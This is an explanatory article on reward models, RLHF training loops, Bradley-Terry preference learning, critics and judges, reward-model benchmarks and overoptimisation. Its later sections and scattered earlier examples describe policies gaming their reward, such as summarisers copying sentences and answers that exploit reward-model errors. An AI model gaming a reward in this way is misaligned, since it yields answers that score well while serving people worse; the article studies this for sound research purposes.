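# Reward models as a source of preference feedback, and their use in training critics and judges

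## Reward models, critics and judges: the terms and the training loop

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of text a single number, meant to represent how much a person would like it. Developers build one by showing people two or more answers to the same question, recording which they prefer, and fitting the network to those choices. They then train another language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward rather than by imitating examples. Developers can also use the human choices and the resulting scores to train models that evaluate other models' work. These include critics, which describe what is wrong with an answer, and judges, which decide which answer is better.

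### Why people compare answers

Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward function, a rule that turns every outcome into a number. A video game's score is one example. For most of what people want from a machine, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation would often produce behaviour that satisfies the rule but not the person. Demonstrations don't help when people can recognise a good result but can't produce one. People also can't give every reward themselves, because training may take thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward model, people label a small sample and the model predicts their choices for the rest. In the paper's experiments,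 people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent ratings of each output on a scale, and Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same experience with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. But a preference label records only which of two outputs someone preferred, not why.

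In early work, Christiano's team used simulated robots and Atari games. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons of short video clips, collected in under an hour. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, asking labellers to pick the best of four texts. About 5,000 choices were enough to change the style of its writing. For summaries, 60,000 choices produced "smart copiers" that copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and supervised their labellers closely. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only by imitation. In *Training language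 models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to instructions of all kinds to produce InstructGPT. Labellers preferred answers from the version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method.

### The training loop

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats InstructGPT's recipe as canonical. The recipe starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text and may well follow a question with similar text instead of an answer. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate them. This step, supervised fine-tuning, produces the first version of the policy, the model that the rest of the process improves.

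Next, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The fine-tuned models wrote most of the answers. Ranking K answers gives a preference label for each of K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 labels and nine yield 36. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors for the work. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so some of the noise in a reward model comes from the labels it is trained on.

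Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a fine-tuned model. They removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of next word, and had the network output a single score instead. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, to save computing power and because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

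In the last step, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person looks at these answers. The reward model scores each answer as a whole, only after it is complete, so the algorithm has to determine which words contributed to the score.

Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process. The new comparisons are needed because the policy's output moves away from the kind that people originally compared. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

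A second safeguard is built into the reward itself. Stiennon and colleagues write it as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The fraction compares the probability of that answer under the current policy with its probability under the fine-tuned model the policy started as. If training has made an answer 100 times likelier, the logarithm is about 4.6 and the answer loses 4.6β points. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the subtracted term is known as the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model learned. A larger β holds the policy nearer its starting point.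 The penalty is blind to quality, though: a real improvement costs as much as a trick that fools the reward model, if both are equally far from where the policy began.

### PPO, GRPO and best-of-N

All three language projects above used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round, the policy generates a batch of answers, and PPO estimates an advantage for every token (a word or piece of a word), which is how much better the result was than expected. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The expected result comes from a separate value function, which predicts partway through an answer what reward the finished answer will get.

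Large updates can wreck a policy, so PPO limits each one. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits, typically 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good token has become 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still brings no further gain in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy counts as 0 and the best result as 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with these limits and −0.39 with no limit at all. Clipping restrains a single round of updates, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance travelled.

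A value function can be as large as the policy, and it has to train alongside it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without one. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

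Four answers with rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update usually keeps PPO's clipping. A drawback of GRPO is that it needs many samples per prompt. *RePO* (2025) also points out that a group whose rewards are all equal has advantages of zero and contributes almost nothing to learning. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how large the differences between rewards are. Rewards of 2.01, 2, 2 and 1.99 give the same four advantages, so a difference that is only noise in the reward model can affect the policy as much as a real one.

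GRPO works with any source of reward. *OR Else* (2026) describes it with reward-model scores, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes it with a program that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other. Training on such program-checked answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert describes it as now a separate stage, alongside RLHF, in how developers finish a language model. Learned rewards are still necessary where no program can check the answer.

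The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N, which involves no reinforcement learning. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, but it has to write N answers to every question. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. As N grew, summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a lower quality, than those chosen by the reward models. Best-of-N is still a form of optimisation, so a larger N also selects more strongly for whatever the score rewards by mistake.

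### Four roles

The word "critic" causes most of the confusion in this field because it has two meanings. In reinforcement learning, it is the old name for the value function. Schulman and colleagues label their algorithm "Actor-Critic Style", and when *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes GRPO as omitting "the critic model", the missing part is the value function. Researchers who want to help people check AI output use the word for a language model that writes criticism in ordinary prose.

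| Role | Input | Output | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and a finished answer | One number | Preference labels |
| Value function | A prompt and the answer so far | A prediction of the final reward | The rewards that the policy's own answers receive |
| Critic | A question and an answer | A critique: text that points out particular flaws | Critiques written by people, scores from a reward model for critiques, or the corrections that its critiques lead to |
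| Judge | A question and one or more answers | A verdict: a score or a choice, often after written reasoning | Preference labels, or no extra training at all |

The value function and the reward model are easy to confuse because both output a number, and because Stiennon and colleagues start the value function as a copy of the reward model. The two then come to differ because only the value function keeps learning during reinforcement learning. A judge can also overlap with a reward model. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes a simple judge, a language model that is given a conversation, two possible responses and a principle, and told to reply only "A" or "B". If developers use a judge's verdict as the reward in training, the judge becomes a generative reward model.

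### One function, four evaluations

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, illustrate their critic, CriticGPT, with a small security task. The user wants a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer checked the path with startswith(), which tests whether one string begins with another. In simplified form:

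```python
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise ValueError("Access denied")
    return open(full)
```

The function blocks a path such as "/safedir/../etc/passwd", because abspath() resolves the ".." before the check. But it opens "/safedir_old/keys.txt", because that path also begins with "/safedir". It also follows a symlink (a file that points to another location) inside "/safedir", even if the target is outside that directory.

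Suppose that a second answer closes both holes but is longer and less readable, and that the preference labellers tended to miss bugs of this kind. The reward model takes the prompt and one whole function at a time, and returns, say, 1.3 for the first function and 0.9 for the second. It doesn't explain either score, and it wrongly ranks the first function higher.

The value function predicts the final reward while the policy is still writing. After the abspath() line, it might predict 1.1. The finished function then scores 1.3, so the tokens after that line, including the faulty check, did about 0.2 better than expected, and PPO makes them more likely. The value function is working correctly, because its target is the reward model's score, and the code's safety matters only as far as that score reflects it.

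A judge compares the two functions and outputs "A" or "B". If it learned from the same labels, it may well choose the first function too. But unlike the reward model, it can reason in writing before it chooses. It could trace what each function does with a path like "/safedir_old/keys.txt", though nothing guarantees that it will try that path.

The critic gets the question and the first function and writes a comment on the faulty line. CriticGPT's comment called the startswith() check insecure, named symlinks and similarly named directories as ways around it, and recommended os.path.commonpath() or something more robust. The diagnosis is right, but commonpath() fixes only one of the two problems. It compares whole directory names, so it rejects "/safedir_old", but a symlink still gets through unless the code first resolves it with os.path.realpath(). A labeller can check all this in a few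 minutes by creating the directory and the symlink and calling the function, whereas a score of 1.3 or a bare "A" gives them nothing specific to test.

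## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

Developers use the Bradley-Terry model to turn preference labels into a score for each answer. The model assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons, and chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

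### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Let r(x, A) be the score of answer A to prompt x. The model sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top gives the second form. The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time.

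Training uses the formula in reverse. Developers know the labels and look for the scores that make those labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair then contributes a loss of

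$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the other one. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A, and 1.31 if they chose B.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the person chose A | Loss if the person chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
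| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each training step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, with a strength equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the second row, that strength is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if they chose B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of "implicit hard-example mining", because pairs that the model already predicts well have little effect. It also gives mistaken labels a large effect. If the model correctly gives one answer a 95% chance of being preferred and a labeller clicks the other by mistake, the strength is 0.95, compared with 0.05 for a correct click.

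When people split 73 to 27 between two answers, the upward and downward pushes on the gap between the answers' scores balance at a gap of 1. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one answer, which can differ from how much better that answer is. For example, the gap is about 3 if 95% of people prefer a text with one typo corrected, but 0.4 if 60% prefer a brilliant essay to a good one.

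The absolute level of the scores has no meaning. Adding 5 to scores of 2 and 1 gives 7 and 6, but the gap is still 1, so neither the prediction nor the loss changes. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so the labels can't be used to tell whether a tax answer that scores 3 is better than a poem that scores 1. Before reinforcement learning began, Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that their labellers' own written answers averaged 0. GRPO doesn't need this convention because it subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a reward model's accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, rather than reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

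### The network and its labels

A reward model's internal state at the last token of an answer is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The scalar output layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that if training left these lists unchanged, it would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two answers' lists. In practice, training adjusts the whole network, so the lists change too.

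A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but these are not independent evidence because each answer appears in several of them. In a ranking of nine, every answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When Ouyang's team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training pairs closely but doing worse on new ones. They solved this by processing each ranking as a unit and averaging the loss over its pairs. The reward model then scores each of the nine answers only once and uses those scores for all 36 pairs.

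Training reward models for a single pass through the data became standard practice, but it isn't always best. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with different base models, data and settings, and eight of their 18 best were trained for two passes.

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Of the prompts in the reward model's dataset, 46% asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English. The team took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

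The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 73% of the time. A second group, who had produced none of it, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Agreement is lower on harder tasks. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking.

Disagreement between labellers limits how often a reward model can match their labels, but the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose every pair is equally hard, and each labeller picks the more popular answer 84% of the time. Two labellers then agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²), and a perfect predictor of the popular answer matches 84% of labels. If labellers instead always agree on 45% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they still agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect predictor also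 matches only about 73% of labels. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4%, which is close to the limit in the second case but more than 11 points below it in the first. Researchers would need several labels on each pair to tell which case is closer to the truth.

### Preference cycles

Scores put answers in an order, so if A scores above B and B scores above C, then A scores above C. Human preferences don't have to fit such an order. For example, 70% of people could prefer A to B, 70% could prefer B to C, and 70% could prefer C to A.

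A score gap of 0.85 fits a single 70% preference. Three such gaps around the circle would put A 2.5 points above itself, but the three gaps must add up to zero. Because the loss is a convex function of each gap, any uneven set of gaps that adds up to zero has a higher loss than three gaps of zero. The best fit therefore gives A, B and C the same score. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as predicting 50% for every pair, while a predictor that could output 70% for each pair would reach 0.61.

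The equal scores look like indifference, although people have a clear preference on every pair. This can happen even when everyone is rational. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Collecting data as rankings can also hide a cycle within one labeller's choices, because a labeller who ranks all three answers has to put them in a single order.

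One repair is to drop the score and train the policy directly on preference probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a framework by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues (2024), which in its simplest form maximises the chance that the policy's answer beats one from a fixed reference policy, minus a KL penalty. If the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often, each answer wins half the time and training favours none of them, as with equal scores. If it instead writes B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, A wins 64% of comparisons, B 50% and C 36%, so training favours A. The method can therefore use preferences that the scores lost, but the answer it favours depends on how often the reference policy writes each one.

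Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, but it doesn't solve the problem because its loss still comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Another method, DRPO, can tolerate a wrong formula because its estimate of how often one answer beats another converges on the truth if either the preference model or the model of the reference policy is correct. Liu, Shi and Sun give theoretical guarantees for these methods, but how much the methods improve answers on real data with cyclic preferences remains open.

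### Labellers with opposed tastes

The formula also assumes that everyone shares the same scores. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and each person picks their preferred kind 90% of the time. Short answers then win 58% of comparisons, and the reward model scores them 0.32 points higher. The gap would be 2.2 for the first group alone and −2.2 for the second. The pooled score describes neither group, and the labels look like those of a single group that slightly prefers short answers. A policy trained on this score moves towards short answers for everyone, including the 40% who prefer long ones.

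The most modest repair gives each labeller a reliability, β, and multiplies the gap by it:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, \beta) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,A) - r(x,B)\,]\big)$$

When two answers' scores differ by 1, a labeller with β = 2 picks the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Training can then give careless labellers less weight. But a positive β never changes which answer a labeller is more likely to pick, so this version accounts for carelessness but not for real disagreement. Later versions let β depend on the type of prompt or the labeller's background, which helps when someone is reliable about code but not about medicine.

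Personalised reward models also take information about the labeller as input, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. This can separate the two groups in the example if the developers recorded who gave each label. The PRISM dataset records this for its 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that the hardest part is then deciding what to estimate. A developer with a separate score for each group still has to choose whether to train one policy on the average, protect the group that fares worst, or train several policies.

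A related design splits the score by quality instead of by person. The reward model ArmoRM predicts separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small network weights the scores based on the prompt. This loses less information than a single score, but two people who send the same prompt still get the same weights.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a reward model trained on some labellers' choices predicts the choices of others. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. The small drop suggests that these labellers had similar preferences. But they had all passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the result is only weak evidence about people in general.

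### Answers unlike the training data

A reward model gives a score to any text, including kinds of text that no labeller ever compared. Neither the score nor the predicted probability that people will prefer one answer to another shows how much relevant data the model had. A prediction of 50% can mean that people are known to split evenly or that the model has no relevant examples, and a prediction of 99% can be an extrapolation from very different answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this overconfidence to the standard design, in which each answer gets one fixed internal representation and one fixed score.

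A common repair is to use an ensemble of separately trained reward models. Suppose three models score a familiar answer 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 points above some baseline answer, and a strange one 4.5, 3.0 and 0 points above it. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0. If the developer subtracts the standard deviation from each average, the familiar answer scores higher, 1.9 against 0.6. The common baseline is needed because each model's raw scores can include a different arbitrary constant, which alone might make them disagree. An ensemble reduces errors that are peculiar to one model. It doesn't help when all the models learned the same mistake from the same labels, because they then agree. It also multiplies the computation needed to train and run the reward model.

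Duan's team get an uncertainty estimate from a single network. For each answer, their model produces a probability distribution over a set of factors, most of them close to zero, and the weights that combine the factors into a score also have a distribution. The spread in the factors represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and the spread in the weights represents what the model hasn't learned. The model averages over both to predict a preference, so uncertainty lowers its confidence. For example, if the gap between two answers' scores is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the averaged prediction is 74%, whereas a fixed gap of 2 would give 88%. Duan and colleagues report that the method reduced overoptimisation and was more robust than strong alternatives when the test data differed from the training data.

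Developers can also use a reward model's uncertainty to decide what to label next. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a new label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference. Labelling a pair at 50% therefore gives about five times as much information as labelling a pair at 95% whose responses differ as much. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a practical version of this idea in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. For each test pair that their current reward model got wrong, they searched a pool of unverified pairs for up to eight similar ones. For a pair it got right with 90% confidence, they fetched only one. Language models then labelled the new pairs, guided by similar examples that humans had labelled. After eight rounds, the team used the resulting reward models to filter a much larger collection without further human work.

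The researchers trained eight reward models on the resulting 26 million pairs, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The best, with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks they used. They also compared several models built on Gemma-2-27B. The versions with modified losses did worse on average than the original, though the researchers caution that this holds only for that series. So far, better labels have improved measured accuracy more than better loss functions have. But all of the pairs came from public collections, so the dataset still has gaps wherever a newly trained policy writes in ways those collections don't cover.

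### How developers test reward models

The standard test counts how often a reward model gives the right answer the highest score, using answers it didn't see in training. The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench (2024), paired a good answer with a bad one. By 2025, leading models scored above 90% on it, and those scores had become hard to trust. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the makers of one leading model had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts.

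RewardBench 2 is harder. Each question outside the Ties domain has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased messages from real users. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The last column below gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama 3.1, which has the highest average in Malik and colleagues' table, at 84.1%.

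| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do | Skywork score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Prefer the answer without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Prefer the answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Prefer the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer the answer that refuses or helps as it should | 96.7 |
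| Focus | 495 | Prefer the answer that stays on topic | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Score all correct answers above all wrong ones, and close together | 81.2 |

The Ties domain uses prompts with several correct answers to test score gaps that pair-by-pair accuracy doesn't measure. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model scores all seven above "brown", and separates right answers from wrong ones by more than it separates "red" from "green". Otherwise, a policy in training can gain more reward by always answering "red" than by learning to be correct.

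Scores have since risen. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports 90.7% for a judge that compares answers in pairs against written criteria, and 86.1% when the same judge scores each answer separately. The judge is Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than Skywork's. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the system scored 75.1%, below the 78.2% of a Skywork reward model also built on Qwen3-8B.

Small differences between such figures can come from the method of counting. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model at 87.6% on RewardBench 2 and at 95.0% when the same material was split into pairs. The second score is higher because beating one wrong answer is easier than beating three. The gap between 87.6% and the published 84.1% may come from averaging. The published figure weights every domain equally, and weighting every prompt in the table above equally would raise it to about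 89%.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. Other tests leave more room for improvement. On *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), where reward models pick the best of several long research reports, the 8-billion-parameter, Llama-based Skywork model scored about 62.

### What accuracy predicts

A reward model can have a high average score and still have a serious weakness. An older Skywork model based on Gemma scored 94.3% on RewardBench. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, it got 88.9% of the easy pairs right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, according to figures in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). In the hard pairs, the worse answer has the more impressive style, and random guessing would get 50% right. Liu and colleagues found that, across 31 open reward models, an increase in RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% brought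 no consistent gain on seven newer tests.

The benchmarks also measure different things. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model scores correct answers higher than incorrect ones. Programs, language models and manual checks determined which answers were correct. It doesn't measure how well a reward model predicts people's choices when they disagree. Skywork's Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter model scores 93.7% on RewardBench, but 70.6% on a benchmark of real users' preferences. Some of that gap may come from disagreement among the users, which no reward model could remove.

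More accurate reward models lead to better answers in best-of-N sampling. Malik's team had a policy write 16 answers to each prompt from several standard tests, then had 113 reward models each pick the best one. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team used 17 reward models to train a policy that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so higher accuracy within that range made almost no difference. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different base model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a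 top reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training.

This is partly because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that scores every right answer 0.01 points higher than the wrong one has perfect accuracy, but it predicts a preference of just over 50% each time and gives PPO almost no difference in reward to learn from. A calibration test would catch the weak predictions, because it checks whether answers predicted to win 73% of the time actually do. On the small differences in reward, Malik's team cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that training is affected by both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores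 across the policy's own answers.

The source of the test answers also matters. RewardBench 2 drew its answers from 20 existing models and some human writers. Best-of-N with 16 samples stays close to what an existing policy writes, so the test answers resemble the ones the reward model will score in use. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy toward whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Such answers may be rare or absent in the held-out pairs, in which case the measured accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

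## What happens when a model is trained to maximise the score

When a policy is trained against a reward model, its score rises, and at first its answers usually improve too. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. This problem is called overoptimisation or, in many papers, reward hacking. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers detect it by comparing the score being maximised, the proxy reward, with a more trusted score, the gold reward.

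### Overoptimisation and ordinary error

Even an accurate reward model can be overoptimised. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the reward model score it far too high. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the flaw barely changes the model's measured accuracy. But a set of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and best-of-N will then select it. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because each high reward makes the phrase more common.

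Random noise in the scores causes a milder problem. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer 2 points above average on the proxy will then, on average, be only 1 point above average on the gold reward, because half the apparent gain is noise. Choosing a higher proxy score still gives a higher gold score on average, so this kind of noise can't make answers worse on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) attributes the eventual fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

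### The founding experiment

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao's team used a reward model instead. The gold reward came from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was also used to label 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

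With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the results, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α represents how quickly optimisation improves the answers, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, and didn't derive them from a theory. They chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, then tested it on new data, where it predicted results for N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

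Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and its height is βd*.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which depends only on the number of samples, N. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, so the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to about 147 samples.

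| N | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Best-of-N is hard to overoptimise by accident because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Sixteen samples give 90% of the possible gain, and increasing N from 147 to 1,000 loses only 5% of that gain.

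Reinforcement learning has no such brake. With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, the gold reward peaks at 1.11 when d is 7.4 (a KL divergence of 55) and returns to zero when d is 20 (a KL divergence of about 400). Gao's team found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly linearly. On this curve, a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

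The two methods' KL divergences aren't comparable. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to reach the same gold reward, partly because changes to a policy can increase the divergence without affecting the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Larger reward models resisted overoptimisation better. More labels also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Quadrupling the number of labels improved results more than training on the same labels four times, which had no benefit. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

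One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which had a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, so even the gold reward model scored it higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its data, but not any gap between those labels and what people want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

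Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward. A quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-N curve, fits about as well, so the rise and fall in gold reward is better established than the exact formula.

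### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. They prove that the average gain in gold reward can't exceed

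$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation can't raise the limit, however cleverly a method uses the labels.

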